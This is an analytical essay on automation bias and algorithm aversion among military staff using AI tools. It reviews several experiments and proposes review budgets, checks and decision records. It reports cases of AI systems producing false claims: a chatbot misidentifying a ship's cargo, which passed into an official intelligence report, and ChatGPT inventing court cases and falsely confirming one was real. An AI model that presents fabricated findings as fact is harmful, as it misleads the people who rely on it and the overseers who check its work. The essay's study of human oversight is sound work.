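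People who think they are good at a task also tend to turn down help with it, sometimes wrongly. Dobos and colleagues add that people are used to relying on their senses and may prefer what they see for themselves, even when they accept that the machine is probably right. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) describes a 2019 study by Castelo and colleagues, who found more aversion when an algorithm predicted how a speed date would go than when it predicted financial results. If officers react the same way, they will accept a machine's fuel estimate more readily than its recommendation on how much risk the patients should run.

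Blame may also make officers more likely to reject advice to use force. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame a harmful failure to act less than a harmful act. Refusing a sound strike is a failure to act. If everyone, including the officer, therefore sees it as less serious than approving a bad strike, refusing is the safer choice for the officer, whoever gave the advice.

The same officer can follow wrong advice and reject right advice in a single day, so a low rate of one error is not evidence of a low rate of the other. Kahn and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, although it measured one error much better than the other.

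### Aircraft, friend or enemy

The West Point experiment repeated one that Horowitz and Kahn had run in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's by comparing the shape of its wings and tail with a guide. They practised five times with feedback and no time limit, then completed ten test rounds with either 10 or 7 seconds to look.

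After the first answer, most participants received advice and could change their minds. The researchers told them that the advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and that the adviser had either undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, and it was right about half the time. Because there were only two possible answers, the advice was no more accurate than guessing, but participants had no way of knowing this.

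Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with how much they knew about AI and had used it. It rose from about 20 per cent among those with the least background to a peak of 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they have. In their view, beginners are averse to AI, people with slightly more background trust it too much, and the best informed rely on it appropriately.

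The middle of that curve is more convincing than its end. The researchers counted a change of answer the same way whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. The best-informed people changed their answers less often than the beginners whom Horowitz and Kahn describe as averse. Their rate of 16 per cent might reflect good judgement or a stronger aversion to AI, and only the accuracy of their final answers could show which.

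For the West Point version, in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues did look at accuracy, comparing 236 cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to confirm the answer.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
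| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 trials (3.9%) | 143 trials (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting right AI advice | 229 trials (44.4%) | 718 trials (45.1%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong advice, in trials where the advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they are shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, and in about half of those the advice was right. The rates roughly double in the last row, which comes from a statistical model that uses only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for sex, age, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The 95 per cent intervals are wide, at 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians, but they do not overlap.

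The rejection figures of about 44 and 45 per cent need more caution. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked for trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals suggest that they also counted trials in which it did not. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, the expected total is 236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524 trials, close to the 516 they report. If they had counted only contradictions, the total would be nearer 260.

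In most of the 229 trials counted as rejections of right advice, the cadet had probably already given the right answer, the AI agreed, and there was nothing to change. Cadets had been correct in 77 per cent of their practice rounds. If about 258 of the 516 trials had right advice, treating all 229 as real rejections would mean that cadets turned down right advice nine times out of ten. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they say that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that cadets are averse to algorithms, or that they are as averse as civilians.

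The same way of counting may hide part of the gap in automation bias between cadets and civilians. Someone whose first answer is wrong has no right answer to give up when the advice is also wrong. If first answers were as accurate in the test as in practice, cadets had a right answer to lose in about 77 per cent of the trials with wrong advice, and civilians in about 52 per cent. Dividing the predicted rates by those shares gives about 11 per cent for the cadets and 35 per cent for the civilians. These estimates are rough because the test was harder than the practice.

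Why the cadets did better is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped, but say they cannot prove it. Once the statistical model accounted for group, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted errors, which counts against a simple explanation based on skill or knowledge of AI. The groups also differed in ways the model could not adjust for. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. All the cadets attended an American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, for bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course grade. Only 20 of the cadets' trials ended in an automation-bias error.

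The experiment also could not test for omission errors, where people relax because no alert has appeared, since participants could not revise their answers when no advice arrived. Some officers may have relaxed for this reason before the strike on the school in Minab.

How a headquarters describes its tools may also affect whether people accept their advice. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, 8.5 against 4.6 per cent. A summary table in the same paper gives overall rates about twice as high, so the ratio is safer to use than the levels. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so the word "tested" raised acceptance although the advice was no better. In real life, it is sensible to give more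 weight to a tested system.

### Strikes, gunners and stated trust

The largest experimental study of serving personnel found aversion to AI. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that supports targeting decisions and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, reports the results. Participants received information from either the system or human intelligence officers, then decided whether to approve strikes. They were more willing to approve when the information came from people, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

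Shereshevsky writes that more detail eliminated the gap between the two sources. The abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, makes the more cautious claim that features explaining the AI's output reduced aversion and led to "more thoughtful evaluations". According to a reader's comment under the post, the second experiment gave participants three pieces of source data for each strike.

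Interpreting the finding of no automation bias requires knowing whether the system was ever wrong. Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions a strike for which the advice was wrong. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, by Shereshevsky, Gross and Shandler, describes the project's plan to give military personnel target intelligence from either AI or human analysts and see which they deferred to more. Such a comparison can show that people prefer the human source, but it cannot show how often they would approve a mistake unless some of the advice is known to be wrong.

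The experiment also does not show whether officers approved strikes too easily in general. If they approved 80 per cent of strikes proposed by people and 70 per cent of identical strikes proposed by the machine (invented figures), they would count as averse to the algorithm but might still be approving far too many of both. This makes the experiment easier to reconcile with the anonymous accounts of twenty-second target reviews in Gaza. Survey participants also have no superior counting approved targets, and may be more careful because researchers are watching. Shereshevsky himself calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations and asks for caution.

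In August and September 2024, Dobos and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy 12 short video clips each and asked them to decide whether to fire. The cadets played gunners who controlled a remote weapon from a shelter and covered soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. In each clip a stranger appeared, carrying a gun or a harmless object such as a camera or phone. The cadets could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of an AI system that recognises objects, and some of the labels were wrong.

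The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions, whether they were right or wrong. The object the stranger carried often made a very large difference. For the higher-resolution clips with a rifle or a camera, the published coefficients imply that cadets decided correctly about 93 per cent of the time for a rifle and only 29 per cent for a camera, assuming the model is a standard logit and everything else is average. On that estimate, they shot most of the people holding cameras. Correct labels could therefore have prevented many mistakes, but they had no measurable effect.

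Correct labels seemed not to help the cadets, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Given the margin of error, a correct label could have raised the 29 per cent to about 38 per cent for the same clips. The researchers had also warned the cadets that labels might be inaccurate, which may have led some to ignore them. And each cadet could see the stranger on the screen, so a label was a second opinion, whereas a commander who hasn't read an order has only the summary to go on.

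Surveys of trust add less than their titles suggest. Paul Lushenko ran a conjoint experiment with senior US officers, varying the features of AI described to them for strategic decisions and measuring how much they would trust it. Kahn and colleagues, who cite this survey and an earlier one of American cadets by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, summarise the work as showing trust in AI in theory along with a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". The cadets in their own study responded similarly. They were more enthusiastic than the civilians about AI's benefits, but more of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than people, whereas clearly more civilians agreed than disagreed.

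These answers help to show which features officers say they care about, but not what an officer does with a recommendation at 17:30. Somebody can sincerely say they favour strict oversight, which takes no effort, and still fail to open the theatre order because the check takes an hour.

### Puzzles with an AI's help

The clearest evidence of people following wrong AI advice comes from outside the armed forces. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three preregistered experiments, with plans fixed before data collection, on 1,372 people. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people want to say ten.

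Participants could consult a generative AI that was sometimes accurate and sometimes faulty. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting the AI's output with little scrutiny, overriding both intuition and deliberation. The difference in accuracy between people with an accurate AI and people with a faulty one was large (Cohen's *h* = 0.81). A difference of that size would appear, for example, if people solved 70 per cent of the puzzles with the accurate AI and 31 per cent with the faulty one. People who trusted AI more surrendered more often, as did those who scored lower on reasoning ability or enjoyed effortful thinking less.

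Using the AI also made people more confident, even after it had made errors. This matters in a headquarters, where a commander may ask an officer how sure he is. If the AI has made the officer more confident regardless of whether its advice was right, the commander learns less than before from the answer "very sure".

Shaw and Nave report that time pressure in the second experiment changed how well people did overall but did not eliminate the pattern. An accurate AI made up for some of the accuracy people lost under pressure, and a faulty one lowered their accuracy with or without pressure. In the third experiment, payment for each item and feedback on the answers gave people reason to care about being right, but did not eliminate their surrender to the AI.

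It is uncertain how far these results apply to soldiers. No lives depended on the answers, and the puzzles are designed to mislead intuition, so people may have had little faith in their own answers. But the experiments resemble a staff officer's work in two ways that the aircraft and the gunner's screen do not. The AI answered reasoning problems, and people had to think a problem through to check its answer, because they had no picture to compare with a guide.

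### Whether speed and detail raise over-reliance

"Speed" can mean how quickly the tool answers or how little time the reader has. None of these experiments varied the tool's response time. An answer that arrives in three seconds might seem effortless and therefore authoritative, or careless.

There is less evidence than one would expect on how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn treat the effect of time limits as well established by earlier research, so they did not set out to test it. In their experiment, people with AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. But those rounds combined a shorter time limit with more hidden features, so the increase can't be attributed to the time limit. With advice from a human analyst, the increase was 4.1 points. Harder conditions made people rely more on both kinds of adviser,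 with no sign that the effect was specific to AI. It is also reasonable to follow advice more often when one can see less.

Shaw and Nave tested time pressure on its own and found that over-reliance persisted under it, which does not show that time pressure increased over-reliance. Giving officers more time may therefore not make them check the tool's output. They still need enough time to do so, because a deadline can prevent a check without changing how much they trust the tool.

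The effect of detail on acceptance is better documented. In the Israeli experiments, participants were less willing to approve a strike on an AI's information than on a human officer's, and extra information narrowed or closed that gap. This made their reliance on the AI better calibrated if the extra detail helped them tell sound recommendations from unsound ones. If it would have raised approval just as much for an unsound recommendation, it only made the system more persuasive. The published summaries do not establish which was the case.

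Research outside the armed forces is mixed on whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* reports that many studies have found they do. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations can also make misplaced trust more likely if they are too simple or too demanding to follow, particularly for people who know little about AI. An explanation helps when it gives the reader something to check. For example, engineers can confirm the inspection date in "Bridge inspected nine days ago, limit seven days", while "The coast road is faster and has a good safety record" gives a reason but nothing to verify.

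The table separates what these experiments tested from what people often infer from them.

| Possible cause of over-reliance | What has been tested | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| The tool answers fast | Nothing in these experiments | That instant answers seem more authoritative |
| The reader has little time | Time pressure did not remove over-reliance in puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | That pressure makes officers more likely to accept wrong advice |
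| The output is detailed | Detail raised acceptance of AI information about strikes (Shereshevsky and colleagues) | That detail makes people accept wrong advice |
| The tool is nearly always right | Steady high accuracy led to more errors than varying accuracy (the review by Lyell and Coiera) | That the same happens to a staff over months of use |
| The output summarises doctrine or orders | Nothing in these experiments | That any of the other results apply |

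The last row is the most important for a headquarters that uses document tools. No commander in these experiments had to make a decision after reading a quickly produced, detailed summary of doctrine. The Brazilian Air Force pilot study came closest in subject because it used a technical manual, but its analysts never worked with the tool's answers. Claims that AI summaries make commanders over-reliant, or that military training protects them, are therefore extrapolations from experiments with aircraft silhouettes, strike approvals and puzzles.

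### Why the results clash

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure "bias" differently. Kahn and colleagues, like Shaw and Nave, gave people wrong advice and observed how they used it. The Israeli researchers compared two sources of information. Horowitz and Kahn counted how often people changed their minds. A group could be averse in the Israeli sense, because it approves fewer strikes when the source is a machine, and still show automation bias in the West Point sense, because it approves some strikes it had enough evidence to reject.

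The remaining differences probably come from the situations, although no study has varied all of them together. The first difference is whether people could check the answer by looking. The Australian cadets could see the stranger and mostly relied on what they saw. The easier rounds at West Point also allowed a visual check, and the cadets, who were good at the task, made few errors of automation bias. The civilians were correct in only about half of their practice rounds, no better than guessing. Taking advice from a system with "extensive testing" is hardly a failure of judgement for someone who is guessing, even if the advice is wrong. Many people didn't check the answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles, which they could do only by reasoning.

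*From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College's press, draws a related distinction between identifying objects and producing plans or analysis. If a model identifies an enemy vehicle, an operator can in principle find out whether it was right, even if not at that moment. If a language model claims that "the coast road best meets the commander's intent", there is no physical object to check the claim against. A document summary falls in between, because an officer can check what it contains much more easily than what it omits.

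Stakes probably matter too. In the Israeli experiments, the aversion was greatest when the expected collateral damage was high. Refusing a strike in which civilians may die is a cautious choice, so caution and distrust of the machine are both reasons to refuse. In the convoy example, no option is obviously cautious, because keeping the buses where they are could also kill people if the dam fails. An officer who wants to be cautious may follow the tool's ranking simply for that reason.

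The effect of blame is harder to assess because the experiments did not vary it for the person making the decision. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, asked members of the American public how much they blame drone operators when a mistake kills civilians, and varied how much of the work the machine did. Their results bear on how the public assigns blame, but don't show whether the prospect of blame makes an operator follow the machine or resist it. It could do either. Refusing a recommended strike leaves nothing to investigate, whereas an officer who departs from the machine's ranked list of roads has to justify that choice if the convoy is late.

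The experiments also gave participants much less experience with the tool than a working staff would have. The argument about reliability depends on a long run of good answers that gradually makes checks seem pointless. Each West Point participant saw ten aircraft, with advice that was right about half the time. Each Australian cadet saw twelve clips, after a warning that the labels could be wrong. Neither experiment lasted long enough for complacency to develop. Automation bias that is rare in a twelve-minute survey could be much more common in a staff that has used the same tool every day for months. It could also be rare there if officers meet enough errors to stay alert, as the section chiefs at Fort Polk did.

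These differences suggest that a commander could be too sceptical of an AI strike recommendation and too trusting of an AI summary of convoy policy. A strike recommendation clearly calls for a decision, needs a signature, and has obvious victims if it is wrong. The summary has none of these features. The officer reading it is gathering background and may not think of it as advice to accept or reject. It is fluent, the rules look familiar, and checking it means opening the documents it was supposed to save him from reading. In these respects, the summary is closer to Shaw and Nave's puzzles than to the Israeli targeting system, and the risk of automation bias is probably higher.

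That argument rests on resemblance, and there are reasons to doubt it. Officers know their doctrine far better than most people know trick puzzles, and may notice at once that an inspection rule is missing. They may also have seen enough invented references to distrust everything a language model produces, in which case the convoy staff would waste part of the afternoon confirming correct statements. Needless checks are also easier to notice than misplaced trust, because they show up in the staff's timetable. If an officer trusts a summary that omits the bridge order, the omission may go unnoticed until the buses reach the bridge.

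## Organising checks when time is short

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report claimed it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim was false, and the analyst who wrote the report had got it from an AI chatbot. Military aircraft were in the air by the time officials found the error. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

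### From a chatbot's answer to a boarding party

The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and asked the chatbot about intelligence from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, which decision-makers are used to trusting, and circulated it.

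Four sources told CNN about plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed troops were preparing to board, according to a summary by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026). Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped to write it, and found the mistake.

It is unclear why they checked the sources. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* credits more experienced analysts who checked the underlying information, but Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, writes that CNN's story leaves the question open. If a standing rule required someone to check the sources before troops boarded a ship, the safeguard worked, though very late, but if one official just happened to be curious, there was no safeguard. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nothing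 public shows which checks the report went through earlier, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had made a mistake.

CNN also could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The account rests on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied it. An official told The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*). The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one source's guess about how China would have reacted.

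Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias. That describes the analyst, who seems to have accepted the chatbot's answer without checking it, better than the officials who planned the boarding. The officials apparently didn't know until the end that AI was involved, and they trusted a colleague and a familiar format. A course on the dangers of chatbots would not have made them suspicious. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher at Stanford and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from. With AI, she said, it is "so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see its origin.

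The readers needed a label on the claim itself. The report could have given the manifest's description of the cargo in one sentence, then stated in the next that a chatbot had identified the cargo as a nuclear component and that no specialist had confirmed this. Anyone planning the boarding would then have known which sentence to question and whom to call. The second use of AI instead obscured which claim to question, because it put the chatbot's guess and the intercepted signals in the same official form.

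Two days before CNN published the story, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, as Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The ship is a good example because people were in the loop throughout. The analyst chose to release the report, and officers chose to prepare the operation. A click on an approval button doesn't prove that the person who clicked it had control. That would also require evidence of what they had checked and whether they had time to refuse.

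Verification takes time, but several officials told CNN that AI is increasing pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report 'Almost Started A War'* reports that they also described a decentralised effort with no single set of standards for verifying what the tools generate. The Pentagon told The Daily Beast that it remains committed to "rigorous verification of all intelligence inputs". A headquarters' ability to verify every input depends partly on how many it receives and how many people it has.

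### A review budget

Suppose three people at a headquarters have to review 240 AI recommendations in a 12-hour shift, and a proper check takes 15 minutes. They have 36 hours between them, which leaves 9 minutes for each recommendation. They can therefore properly check 144 recommendations, and the other 96 go through unchecked.

If 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, there are 12 errors in the shift. Let *N* be the number of recommendations, *e* the share that are wrong, *k* the share that the reviewers check and *s* the share of errors that a check catches. If the reviewers choose what to check at random, the number of errors that pass is

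*N* × *e* × (1 − *k* × *s*)

With *k* at 60 per cent and *s* at 80 per cent, this is 12 × 0.52, or about six errors. Nearly five of those get through because nobody looked at them, and better reviewing would not catch them. Training these three people to spot more errors would therefore do less good than giving them fewer recommendations or more colleagues.

The reviewers could instead give every recommendation nine minutes. This is better if a nine-minute check catches more than 48 per cent of the errors (60 per cent of 80 per cent). It might if the reviewer has to spell out a task or add up fuel, but it may catch nothing if the reviewer has to reach an engineer by telephone.

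Suppose that 60 of the 240 recommendations are serious, meaning that they could lead to a death or an irreversible result, and that these 60 contain three of the twelve errors. The headquarters can review those 60 first, add reviewers, or ask the tool for fewer recommendations.

| Arrangement | Checks in the shift | Errors that pass | Serious errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers, random choice | 144 | 6.2 | 1.6 |
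| Three reviewers, serious recommendations first | 144 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Four reviewers, random choice | 192 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Five reviewers, everything checked | 240 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Three reviewers, flow cut to 144 | 144 | 1.4 | 0.4 |

Sorting by consequence requires no extra staff and removes more than half of the serious errors, although the total number of errors stays the same. It depends on somebody sorting correctly. What people will do if they believe the recommendation is a better guide to its seriousness than the tool's confidence. By that standard, a claim about a foreign ship's cargo is serious, and so is a one-line summary of the bridge order, although it looks like background reading. The reviewers should also choose some of their routine checks at random, to find out whether serious items have been sorted as routine.

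Cutting the flow of recommendations lets the fewest errors through, but the headquarters loses 96 recommendations, about 91 of them sound. The loss is small if they were targets the commander didn't need, but people could die waiting if they were requests to evacuate the wounded. The commander can reduce the loss by cutting the least important requests, which requires knowing why each was made.

Once everything has had one check, extra reviewers are less useful than they look. The headquarters might give each of the 60 serious recommendations a second check by checking fewer routine ones. If the second reviewer catches 80 per cent of what the first one missed, an average of only 0.12 serious errors pass per shift, or about one every eight shifts. But the second reviewer may well miss the same things. In 2000 Linda Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews on a simulated flying task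 were just as likely as people working alone to follow wrong automated advice or miss a problem the automation had not flagged. A second reviewer is most useful when they check a different source, for example by telephoning someone instead of reading the same screen.

The budget also overstates how much the reviewers can check, because nobody works at full attention for twelve hours. If each of the three has nine usable hours, they can make only 108 checks, and between seven and eight errors get through. Rare errors are also easier to miss. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who has passed forty sound recommendations in a row is in a similar position, so the 80 per cent catch rate may fall as the tool improves and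 errors become rarer.

How staff treat unchecked recommendations matters as much as how many there are. If staff act on anything that nobody has rejected, more errors get through the longer the backlog lasts. Holding serious recommendations until someone has checked them causes delay instead, but the commander can at least see the delay. A headquarters should make serious recommendations wait by default and state who may overrule this in an emergency.

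Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspector general investigations in response to the reports about the ship and the school in Minab. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their demand that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". This is a reasonable aim for a report that could lead to a clash with a nuclear power, but it is unattainable as a rule for all output. To let through only one error in ten shifts, the reviewers in the example would have to check everything and catch more than 99 per cent of the errors. When nobody can meet a rule, people tend to sign products off without checking them, so the headquarters has to decide which products must meet this one.

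### Safeguards for one decision

Sorting determines which recommendations a person checks. A commander and staff can check them in several ways, and most of the evidence for these methods comes from outside the armed forces.

Writing down a provisional choice before opening the tool's output takes a commander about five minutes and provides something to compare the output with. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones.

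Writing down a view first also has a drawback. In a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded their own reading of an X-ray first agreed with the AI less often afterwards, whether the AI was right or wrong. They took no longer over the task. The safeguard can therefore replace automation bias with algorithm aversion, so it is worth using where accepting a bad recommendation would do far more harm than rejecting a good one. The staff must also keep the commander's note out of the tool, because the tool could adapt its answer to fit the note.

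Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who Keating thinks is most people's idea of a human in the loop, had such an independent view in 1983. When an early warning system reported an American missile launch, he judged the alarm false, partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. His expectation came from outside the system, so a fault in the system couldn't change it. He was also gambling, and one success doesn't show how often officers in his position would be right.

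Opening the cited source is the most direct check. Reading one paragraph of the theatre order takes about three minutes, while confirming a bridge inspection with the engineers takes most of an hour. A 2008 laboratory experiment by J. Elin Bahner and colleagues offers some support for checking. In it, 24 people ran a simulated process plant with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who followed its false diagnosis tended to be the ones who had looked up the least information to verify its advice. This doesn't prove that more checking would have prevented the mistake, because people who check more may also differ in other ways.

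This safeguard fails when the second source isn't independent of the first. In 2023 a New York lawyer submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and received a false confirmation. An officer makes the same mistake by asking an AI tool to confirm its own summary, or by finding a claim in two intelligence reports without noticing that the second copied the first. For the ship, the useful check was to read the manifest and ask someone who knew how nuclear components would be listed on it.

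A third option is to have an officer argue against the recommendation, which takes perhaps fifteen minutes. David Schweiger and colleagues found in 1986 that groups of management students made better recommendations when some members had to attack a proposal than when the group sought agreement. But people can tell when someone doesn't mean an objection. In a 2001 experiment, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that groups produced more and better solutions when one member really disagreed than when a member played devil's advocate.

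So the commander should first ask whether anyone on the staff prefers another road, and assign the role of objector only if nobody does. The objector needs access to the sources and must speak before the commander does. Even a permanent arrangement can fail. Israeli military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit after the surprise attack of 1973, and Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023. Somebody with authority has to act on the doubts an objector raises.

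Many approval systems require people to give a reason only when they reject the advice, which makes accepting it the easy choice at the end of a long shift. Requiring a reason for both choices removes the difference in effort. Skitka and colleagues found in 2000 that students made fewer errors of automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A written sentence is a weaker form of accountability than the experiment tested.

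Writing reasons takes more time than it seems to. If each takes two minutes, writing one for all 240 recommendations takes 480 minutes, enough for 32 proper checks. Limiting the rule to the 60 serious ones reduces this to 120 minutes, enough for eight checks. People will also learn to type "agree with assessment" if nobody reads what they write. A useful reason includes the fact that decided the matter and where the officer confirmed it, such as "Engineers confirmed by phone at 15:20 that the valley bridge is within its limit".

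A short pause before an irreversible act gives people a last chance to use what they have learned since the decision. The convoy commander has to decide by 18:00, but the buses don't leave until 06:00 the next morning. A ten-minute pause at 05:30 doesn't shorten the planning time, and the staff can ask whether the dam, the bridge or the threat has changed overnight. Officials found the false claim about the ship at about this stage, so a late check can work even when an operation is well under way. The check needs someone with the power to stop the operation, and it should be compulsory, unlike target vetting, which is optional.

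The best evidence on such pauses comes from surgery, and it conflicts. Alex Haynes and colleagues reported in 2009 that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients after eight hospitals introduced a checklist that makes the surgical team stop before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. David Urbach and colleagues found in 2014 that deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent when the Canadian province of Ontario introduced checklists in 101 hospitals, a change that could have been due to chance. Pauses may work better for volunteers, because people who are required to pause may just recite the checklist. Some commanders also have no time to pause. A missile defence crew has only seconds, and if the dam is already breaking, keeping the buses in the town is the decision that can't be reversed.

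Checking a single convoy recommendation and changing the plan already took 170 minutes, including an hour on the sources. An objector and a written reason add about 17 minutes, so the tool's output has to arrive by 14:53 instead of 15:10. If it comes late, the staff should drop the objector before the source check. They should pick the one claim that would reverse the decision if it were false, and confirm it with someone who isn't using the tool.

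### Who does the checking, and how they stay able to

A headquarters that buys software to write its summaries will come under pressure to cut the people who used to write them. It could cut back the staff who produce information and keep those who coordinate the work and answer for it. This is appealing because a tool can draft a timeline, but it can't persuade two units to share a road or be held responsible if they collide.

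AI saves fewer posts than it appears to, because people have to check its output. In a hypothetical staff of 40, 24 people produce information and 16 coordinate and answer for it. If eight people using AI can produce what 24 did, 16 of the production posts are no longer needed for that work. However, checking all 240 recommendations in a shift takes five reviewers, or ten for two shifts, so the headquarters saves only six posts. The reviewers also have to know the subject well enough to spot errors, and most of the suitable candidates will be among the 16 people the headquarters had planned to lose.

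The section chiefs at Fort Polk could spot a false travel time or an invented control measure because they had spent years doing such work by hand. If the software takes over the junior officers' estimates, those officers may become section chiefs without that experience. The staff would look unchanged for several years because the chiefs who had learned to do the work by hand would still be there.

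Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. The error about the ship fits that view if experienced analysts did catch it. But the view is only an impression, and the young cadets at West Point seldom followed wrong advice about aircraft. Skill at the particular task may be what protects people, which usually comes with age but which young people can also have.

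Two studies from other professions suggest how skill might fade. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, the share of patients in whom they found a growth fell from 28.4 per cent before it was introduced to 22.4 per cent after. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so differences in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. The doctors had used the system for only a few months.

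Pilots are closer to a military staff, because their work includes planning as well as control. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks that the automation normally did for them, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. If staff work is similar, officers will still be able to format an order after they have lost the habit of noticing that two of its tasks can't happen at the same time.

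Regular practice without the tool should slow this loss, and it prepares the staff for a network failure or the Pentagon withdrawing the model. The main drawback is that a brigade planning a large exercise by hand will plan more slowly, and it may also produce a worse order. It can limit the delay by doing only mission analysis and one course of action by hand, since early errors do the most damage there. Nobody has shown how often a staff must practise to keep its skill. A headquarters can find out by giving its officers a planning problem of similar difficulty every few months and comparing how many constraints they miss.

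But practising without the tool doesn't teach people to catch its mistakes. In Bahner's experiment, people who had seen the automated aid fail during training checked its advice more carefully afterwards, though some still followed a false diagnosis. Skitka's study of crews found that training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Officers therefore need exercises in which the tool is running but makes mistakes, including leaving things out. A good exercise for the convoy staff would give them a fluent summary of the rules that omits the bridge order.

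### Records that can rebuild the decision

The public can't tell which chatbot misidentified the ship's cargo or what the analyst asked it. Investigators inside the military need to be able to find out. A useful record lets someone who was not there work out what each person knew at the time, and it should contain the following:

- the exact request, any text the user pasted in, and the name and version of the tool and its model
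- the passages or data that the tool retrieved, in the edition it used, with any option it discarded and the rule that removed it
- the output as it appeared on the screen, including the order of the options and any confidence figures
- who opened it, when, and what they checked outside the tool
- the decision, the reason for it, the name of the person who made it, and any disagreement
- every later report that reused the claim, so that a correction can reach the people who have read it

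Software can capture most of this without effort from the staff. It can't capture a telephone call, a doubt someone raised in the corridor or a source an officer read on paper, so somebody has to write those down. For the convoy, the human part of the record could be as short as this.

> **14:05.** Before opening the tool, the commander favoured the hill road because the coast road is closed.
>
> **14:35.** The operations officer read the theatre order in full. The coast bridge is two days past its limit, and there is no exception yet.
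>
> **15:20.** Engineers confirmed by phone that they inspected the valley bridge three days ago.
>
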